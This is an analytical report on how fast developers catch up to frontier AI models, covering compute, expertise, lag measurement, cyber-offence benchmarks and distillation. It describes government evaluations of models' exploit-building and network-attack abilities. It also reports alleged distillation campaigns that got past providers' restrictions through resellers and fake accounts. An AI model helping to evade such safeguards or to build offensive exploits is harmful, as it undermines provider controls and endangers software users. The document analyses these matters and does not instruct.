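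Black, its main contributor, objected that the group had lacked chips more than skill. He told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more chips, and later put the chance that it had the necessary skill at 40% to 50%. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because a team that has never attempted a full-size run does not know what will go wrong. He still thought the group would have had more than a 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough computing power from the start.

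The Chinchilla result strengthens Black's case for the months that followed. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took 9.3×10^22 FLOP, nearly as much as the smaller design needed to match GPT-3. By December 2022, Cottier thought EleutherAI could match GPT-3 if it collected enough text. But others had already released models of that quality, so there was less reason to try. EleutherAI says its focus broadened as public access to large models improved.

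### What held followers back and what helped them

Rethink Priorities ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise second. Compute for a typical project cost about 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81 times), but salaries understate the difficulty of finding people. An actor can rent chips by the hour, whereas experienced engineers may want a contract of a year or two and prefer to work at a famous laboratory. Cottier thought this was one reason governments funded existing teams instead of assembling their own.

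Data mattered less, since collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost about $660,000, according to Rethink Priorities. Followers also did not have to rediscover the method, because the developers of all nine models had published their designs and main training settings. Reusing GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about a month of work. Cottier estimated that published settings save 8% of the total compute for an average replication.

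Followers also benefited from free software. Nvidia's Megatron-LM splits a model across many chips, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed makes large training runs more efficient. AI21 Labs, Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI all used code from Megatron-LM. Black found both tools frustrating to use but was glad to have them. OpenAI had not published its own training code. Cottier estimates that this delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six months) and Meta by only two weeks (one to six weeks). Less experienced actors thus gain more from published code, because a strong team can write its own.

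Rethink Priorities ranked publicity as even more helpful. OpenAI had written the GPT-3 paper to attract little attention, and public interest stayed low for about seven weeks. It then surged in July 2020, when early users posted examples of the model writing working code. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google, which already had the necessary skill, by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this effect came from the publicity rather than from the paper itself or inside knowledge.

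Publicity therefore increases the number of models mostly by leading actors who could already build one to start, while published code increases the number of actors who can build one. This matters for forecasts because an actor that needs only a reason to start can produce a model much sooner than one that must first learn how.

### How much skill still limits the count in 2026

Cottier expected the top developers to become more secretive, and they did. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4 or the details of its training. But knowledge spreads in other ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released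 their own within months. As with GPT-3, once other developers know that a method works, they know where to put their effort.

Engineers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, and some have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. But the richest developers can usually outbid the rest. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is about twofold after adjusting for living costs.

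Epoch AI judges that none of this closes the gap at the frontier. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially those that publish their models, and a follower that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months for its own training run. Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to find out what works for themselves, even with published knowledge.

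An actor that only wants to match GPT-4, however, can use everything that others have published or passed on since 2023.

Skill may now be the larger obstacle at such a level, since staff can cost more than the final run. At the 3x catch-up rate, the computing to match GPT-4 at the end of 2026 costs $1 million to $2 million, even if an inexperienced team needs five times the compute of the final run. Four people at $350,000 each cost about the same, $1.4 million a year. At the 6x rate, the computing costs only about $70,000 on owned chips.

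Four people may also be too few, because Cottier's estimate covers a model that only predicts text, while a GPT-4 equivalent also has to follow instructions. Reasoning models require further skills. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that strong reasoning across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning. For this, a developer has to build many practice tasks, a reliable way to score the answers, and software to run both at scale. A team does not learn to do this from pre-training alone, so a count of the actors who could build a recent reasoning model should assume they need more skill than they would for GPT-3.

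AI systems that write and test code could lower the requirement again by helping a weak team split a model across chips or find out why a run failed. In Cottier's formula, if such help raised the weakest team's utilisation from 30% to 40% and cut K from five to four, its budget would fall from $8.6 million to $5.1 million. For an older capability level, where computing is cheap, replacing some of the engineers would save more.

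The evidence for a large effect was weak in April 2026. Epoch AI judged then that AI systems were, at most, noticeably speeding up research at the leading companies, though it expected a greater effect within a few years. Even a large speed-up there would be little evidence about newcomers, because experts can spot an assistant's mistakes that newcomers might miss. A better test for estimating the number of capable builders would be whether people who have never trained a large model can do it with an AI system's help.

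At the frontier, AI assistance may favour the leaders, who have more chips to run it on and can keep their best systems to themselves. At a fixed level of capability, anyone who can rent a good coding system benefits, so the number of actors able to reach that level could rise quickly. But the company renting out the system could cut off their access, so an estimate should list actors that need such help separately, as it does distillers.

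## How long followers take to match a leading model

Money, chips and skill each limit who can build a model, and an estimate that treats them separately combines the errors in all three. Another approach is to measure the *follower lag*, the time between the first model at a capability level and a later model that matches it. GPT-3's followers took between seven months and a little over two years to match it. For recent models, most estimates lie between three and ten months, and much of the spread comes from how researchers measure the lag.

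### Measuring a lag

The basic way to measure a follower's lag is to count the time between its model's release and the release of the first leading model that scored at least as high on the same test. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google released the first model to pass that score, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind.

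The lag is longer when measured from the release of the leader's model. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150, and Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to reach that score, 256 days (8.4 months) later. The five-month figure is how far behind Kimi K2.6 was on the day it came out, while 8.4 months is how long open models took to match GPT-5, which is closer to what a developer deciding on a release needs to know.

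Averages of how long followers take to match a leading model tend to be too low, because they can include only capability levels that a follower has already matched. If nobody has matched a leading model released a year ago, the lag is at least twelve months, but its final length is unknown, so the average leaves it out.

The lag also depends on what counts as a match. ECI scores are uncertain, and the interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. If a difference of up to three points counts as a tie, Kimi K2.6 also matches Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro. No model beat its score by more than three points until 5 February 2026, so its lag falls from five months to two and a half.

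### Lags in general capability

Epoch AI has used the index for three studies of follower lags:

| Followers | Period | What counts as a match | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | no statistically significant difference | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | follower ahead in at least 5% of resampled scores | 4 months |
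| Chinese models | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | scores within one point | 7 months (range 4–14) |

For the 2026 study, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it drew many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score for each one. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's.

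The gap in points also suggests the longer figure. Open models were eight points behind on average in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

The increase from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to show that open models fell further behind. It is well within the uncertainty of the first study, and the two studies average differently. Epoch AI's October 2025 study averaged over scores, which gives little weight to a long wait if only a few points separate the models involved. The 2026 study averaged over days, which gives such a wait its full weight.

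Differences in method may also explain much of the gap between the four-month lag for open models and the seven-month lag for Chinese ones. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two groups overlap heavily. But the study of Chinese models used a stricter rule for ties and averaged the lag over days from 2023 onwards, including the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4. It also left out Meta's Llama models, which were the best open models for part of that time.

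Lags vary widely around the averages. In mid-2024 Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lag was briefly zero, but GPT-4 had no Chinese equal for 14 months. A developer can use the short lags to estimate the earliest date at which others might match its model, and the long ones to estimate how long it might stay unmatched.

### Lags in hacking ability

A general index can hide differences between skills, and governments care most about a few dangerous ones. The best measurements are of cyberattack skills. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

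AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does. Eighteen tasks suit technical people with little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners, and eight suit experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a set of simulated networks. In "The Last Ones", the simulation AISI describes in most detail, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

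| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | simulated network | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | more than 7 months |

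AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), but DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months, because it did worse there than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model with the hacking skill for the next step may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan.

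The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model with its own benchmarks and got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber skills on par with Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its overall capabilities on par with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months.

The newest estimate is slightly longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models on a version of the index built from cyber tests. In September 2026, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months in an unrelated skill, judging from photographs how far along someone was in assembling IKEA furniture.

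### Why public tests make followers look closer

Leaked benchmark questions and training aimed at popular benchmarks can distort estimates of the lag as well as the catch-up rate. Both raise leading models' scores too, but Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Epoch AI therefore warns that its four-month lag estimate may be too low.

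Open models may lag much further behind closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found them 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Some of the private benchmarks were not fully private, however. If closed developers had seen some of the questions, their models could have reached a given score early, which would exaggerate the gap.

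CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the pattern within a single model. Z.ai had placed the model's coding skills between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished CAISI benchmark, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse there than Claude Opus 4.6, so its lag on that benchmark was more than four months.

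Easy tests cause a similar error. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95%. Nearly every strong model gets almost full marks on such a test, so the scores can't show which model is ahead, and a lag calculated from them would be close to zero.

The contrast between general and specialised tests was even clearer for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that it rivalled the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. The British and American institutes then jointly tested its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a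 working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Distillation might explain why it was much closer to the frontier in general skills than in cyber skills, since American developers block the most dangerous cyber outputs and a distiller cannot easily collect them.

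These benchmarks are partly public. ExploitBench uses vulnerabilities with published fixes, and a model trained later may have seen more about them. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, saw the effect of such exposure when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. Memorised code had helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't always favour followers. But the later model has usually had more chance to learn the answers to a fixed public test.

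### Why some tests make followers look further behind

Evaluators can also underestimate an open model if their test setup doesn't bring out its full ability. AISI says its July tests probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to tune its setup for them. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt format that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. An estimated lag of a few months can depend on a difference of that size.

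Hosting is another source of error. To keep their questions private, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this for GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

AISI also gave each model the same number of tokens, although tokens from open models cost much less. At the developers' listed prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. The repeated runs would help much more if the model sometimes succeeds by luck than if it always stalls at the same step.

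These errors seem smaller than the error from using public tests. AISI describes its own underestimate as slight, whereas moving from public to private benchmarks adds several months to the estimated lag. For recent open models, six months to a year is therefore a better working range than the headline three or four months, at least for skills that developers do not train for specifically.

### Is the gap closing?

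Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open models take to match leading closed models halves with each period of language model history. They divide that history into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the second period, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, this took 8.5 months. In the third, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

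Three periods are little evidence for a halving trend, and the result depends on the starting model and benchmarks chosen for each period. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their combined score.

Other measurements differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shortened between 2025 and July 2026, but Epoch AI's October estimate is at the long end of AISI's new range. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since. Forecasters therefore have no good reason to assume that lags will keep halving.

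### The level of Claude Mythos Preview

Following one capability level from its first builder to later ones avoids some of the problems with averages. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found it a step up from earlier models, especially in attacks with many stages. Four developers have since matched its cyber skills or come close on at least one test, counting Anthropic itself:

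| Developer | Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 57% on ExploitBench, 66% on CTF-Archive |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 41% on ExploitBench, 71% on CTF-Archive |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench; one complete attack on the simulated network in ten attempts |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 50 complete exploits in 410 ExploitBench attempts; Mythos Preview made 56 |

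GPT-5.5 was better than Mythos Preview at CTF-Archive, a CAISI benchmark of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, but worse at building exploits. OpenAI therefore matched Mythos Preview after 16 days if the standard is solving security puzzles, but GPT-5.5 fell slightly short if the standard is exploiting Chrome. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had newer models by July. An AISI chart covered in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the simulated network. These models don't increase the number of builders, because the table already includes both companies.

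It is unclear whether Kimi K3 matches Mythos Preview. It completed a full attack on the simulated network, which few models had done; AISI and CAISI knew of only four publicly released closed models that had. But Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code in any ExploitBench task, so it falls short of Mythos Preview in that skill. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similarly mixed results. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one set, but it had no confirmed solution in a harder set.

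The evidence for GLM-5.3 is stronger but mixed. The figures of 50 and 56 exploits come from Anthropic's own tests, as described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference of six in 410 attempts could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Epoch AI has since reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This confirms that GLM-5.3 is skilled at exploitation, but not that it matches Mythos Preview.

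Irregular's results suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months also doesn't settle the question. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview was public. Counting back from the study's publication in October gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

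In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, Axios reports. By that estimate, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. Z.ai matched it on Anthropic's exploit test in about four months, faster than Amodei's range. On the broader tests by Irregular and Epoch AI, the lag was six to eight months, which is within his range.

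Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued on 26 June that open models had already closed the gap. This was premature, because the best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, scored 21% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it, far below Mythos Preview's 57%. The claim looked much more plausible two months later, when GLM-5.3 appeared.

### Models that leaders have not released

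All these lags run between public dates, but a leader often has a model for months before anyone outside knows of it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. A Chinese model matched GPT-4 about 21 months after that training ended, though only 14 months after the release.

Followers hold their models back too, so the correction is the difference between the two delays:

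lag between trained models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable to the public. If a follower typically releases its model four months after the leader, and the leader waits 114 days between training and release while the follower waits one month, the follower finishes training nearly seven months after the leader. If Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3 is correct, Z.ai matched Mythos Preview about six months after that assumed end of training, four months after the announcement, and two months after Fable's release.

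Which date to use depends on the purpose. A count of the actors able to build a model should use the end of training, because by then an actor has shown that it can build one. A measure of the public's access to an open model should use the date the weights are published. This can be later than the date the model is first offered online. Moonshot, for example, first offered Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

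Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety or commercial reasons, so a follower that matches the best public model may still be well behind the best one in existence. If leaders start to keep their strongest models for internal use, the lag measured from public models could shrink to zero even as followers fall further behind the leaders' internal models.

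### From lags to a builder count

A first approximation to the builder count, N(t), is the number of developers that have released a model at the level by time t, each counted from its first qualifying model. Epoch AI's scores give the following dates for GPT-5's level, an ECI of 150:

| Builders so far | Developer | First model at 150 or above | Release date | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
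| 1 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| 2 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 |
| 3 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6.0 |
| 4 | Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 5 and 6 | Moonshot and Alibaba | Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |

The count rose from one to at least six in under nine months. Six is a minimum because Epoch AI scores only models with enough benchmark results.

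The dates also depend on small differences in score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 149.9 in November 2025, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 reached the same score on 7 April 2026. If scores within a point of 150 qualify, Anthropic joins more than two months earlier, which raises the count at the end of January 2026 from two to three, and Z.ai becomes a seventh builder.

The five followers lagged OpenAI by an average of 6.8 months, but this average does not show how many builders there were at a given time. There were already three by the sixth month. Two capability levels can have the same average lag and very different counts. If three followers arrive after one, two and 15 months, the average lag is six months and there are three builders after four months, including the first developer. If they arrive after five, six and seven months, the average is also six months, but the first developer is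 still the only builder after four months.

Epoch AI's four-month lag for open models is even less informative about how many developers can match a leading model, because it is based only on the best open model. It leaves out closed followers, three of which reached GPT-5's level before any open one did. It also leaves out every open developer after the first, although later ones may be close behind. Moonshot and Alibaba reached GPT-5's level on the same day, and Z.ai had come within a fraction of a point of it two weeks earlier. When CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model from November 2025, it also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier.

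A curve built from release dates leaves out actors that could have built a model but chose not to. It also counts the others too late, because developers release models some time after training them. It may include developers that relied on distillation, which belong on a separate curve. Developers that have not yet reached the capability level should stay in the data with an unknown date, because dropping them would make followers look faster than they are.

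The pattern of catching up also differs between capability levels. Four months after GPT-5, two developers, including OpenAI, had reached its general score. About four months after Mythos Preview, two to four had matched its cyber skills, depending on the test, and results for other large developers could raise that number. OpenAI took 16 days to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while Google took more than three months to match GPT-5. Such short gaps between leaders probably mean that they were working on similar models at the same time, so the second developer's timing is a poor guide to when the fifth or tenth will catch up.

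## Distillation and building on released weights

Six developers had reached GPT-5's level by April 2026. American companies accuse two of them, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training on outputs from the American companies' models. If both needed those outputs to reach that level, only four of the six were independent builders. Many smaller actors instead start from weights that someone else has published. Both approaches cost far less than building a model alone, but they work only while another actor makes a suitable model available.

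### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer collects a set of tasks, gives them to the stronger model, the *teacher*, and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. It removes wrong or badly written answers, then trains its own weaker model, the *student*, to give the remaining answers to the same tasks.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled OpenAI's o1 on a small scale in 2024. According to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, they selected about 5,000 of its answers and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They then used the 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A developer can train later models on the same examples without querying o1 again.

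In the original form of distillation, the student sees more than the teacher's text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the student learns to match all of these by minimising

L = −Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for that token, and p_S(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "car" 60%, "van" 30% and "bus" 10%. A student trained on these probabilities learns that "van" would also have been reasonable, while one trained only on the finished text learns just that the teacher wrote "car". Companies that sell access to a model give customers the text and at most a few of the probabilities, so most outside distillers have to work with the text. Epoch AI points out that calling this text-based training "distillation" is strictly inaccurate, but nearly everyone now does.

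Distillation mainly spares a developer the search for solutions by trial and error. A developer that uses trial and error to teach a model to reason has to build tasks with checkable answers and pay for many failed attempts. The developer of the teacher model has already done this, so a developer that trains on the teacher's outputs gets worked solutions that it would otherwise have to discover or pay experts to write.

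Someone still has to pre-train a capable base model, because the student needs enough general knowledge and skill to learn from the teacher's answers. The Shanghai researchers could work with so few examples because Alibaba had already used 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train their base model. The distiller also needs chips to train the student and to run it afterwards.

### How much of the gap it closes

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on ChatGPT's answers, picked up its style much better than its knowledge. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. The researchers concluded that open developers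 should put their effort into better base models.

DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, with stronger base models and long worked reasoning instead of short answers. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI gives these scores for R1 and four students from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
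|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. The largest student keeps 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA. Even the smallest keeps 86% on MATH, but it answers only 34% of GPQA questions correctly, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A student can evidently learn to work through a familiar kind of problem much more easily than it can learn a broad range of facts.

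*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off more systematically, by training many teachers and students of different sizes. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. If a developer has to train the teacher first and wants only one student, ordinary training usually uses its compute better. Distillation saves an outsider compute mostly because someone else has already trained the teacher. These experiments gave the student the teacher's full probabilities, so they don't show directly what a paying customer could gain from text alone.

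In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether distillation could make up for a lack of chips, assuming a developer that competes with the frontier but has a tenth of the leaders' compute. On GPQA, the models distilled from R1 matched models with several times as much pre-training compute, and on MATH they matched models with hundreds of times as much or more. Epoch AI thought these figures depended too much on the choice of benchmark, so it also looked at compute savings across broader sets of skills.

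Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

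From this, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. A distiller also can't entirely skip the reinforcement learning that strong reasoning seems to require. The estimate can't be much more precise than "several-fold" because some of the evidence measures savings in data and some measures savings in model size, and neither converts neatly into compute.

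The catch-up rate gives a rough idea of how much time such a saving is worth. Suppose distillation divides the compute that a developer needs by g, while better methods divide it by a each year anyway. A developer that loses its teacher and cannot add chips then reaches the same level later by

t = log g / log a years

If g is four, the delay is about 15 months at a catch-up rate of 3x and nine months at 6x. The delay is shorter for a developer that can get more chips.

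### The allegations of 2026 and the replies

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected new methods for avoiding its defences. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three developers and gave the first detailed figures. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added Alibaba and said that seven laboratories in China had run distillation campaigns since the first disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers a separate disclosure that OpenAI made at the end of September.

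| Accuser | Developer | Alleged volume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| OpenAI, September | people with links to Moonshot, and others | 16,000 requests in July |

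Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers got around this through resellers and large numbers of false accounts, and that it attributed each campaign to a developer with high confidence. OpenAI tied only the core of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot. It did not know whether all the accounts belonged to one actor, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

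Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made similar claims. According to ASIS International, a security association, he wrote in an April memo that distillation lets foreign developers offer products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In July he accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, The Decoder reports. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood notes that Google and xAI have also accused Chinese companies.

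The three developers that Anthropic named in February gave no public reply at the time, according to TechInformed. Moonshot did answer the accusation about Kimi K3, telling a Chinese newspaper that the model's gains came from changes to its architecture. China's government also rejected the claim and said the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). Outside researchers were also sceptical and pointed to a lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

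Part of the dispute is about rules, since distillation is a standard technique that American developers routinely use on their own models. When US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July, the regulators defended distillation on those grounds. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. A count of independent builders depends on whether a developer needed the teacher model, not on whether it broke a contract.

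The number of exchanges alone does not show how much they improved each company's models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the examples it used to train the models it distilled from R1, so they can hardly account for much of its models' general ability, though they may have helped with particular skills. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's campaign may have produced 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount in the R1 experiment, and cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that this much could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. Alibaba's campaign allegedly involved more than ten times as many exchanges as MiniMax's, and Anthropic says the answers helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

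People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they give, and so does Anthropic, which supports stricter export controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

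Better evidence comes from what happened when models became harder to distil. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a November 2026 Reuters report based on unnamed sources. According to them, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. The safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If the sources are right, losing some of their access to distillation delayed both developers. Neither stopped developing models, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that same month.

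New limits on chips make the delays harder to interpret. Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for overseas data centres to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. Many Chinese developers had relied on renting overseas computing power, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its rentals. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to slow intermediate releases, which depend on later training phases, and the chip limits to slow the large pre-training runs behind new flagships.

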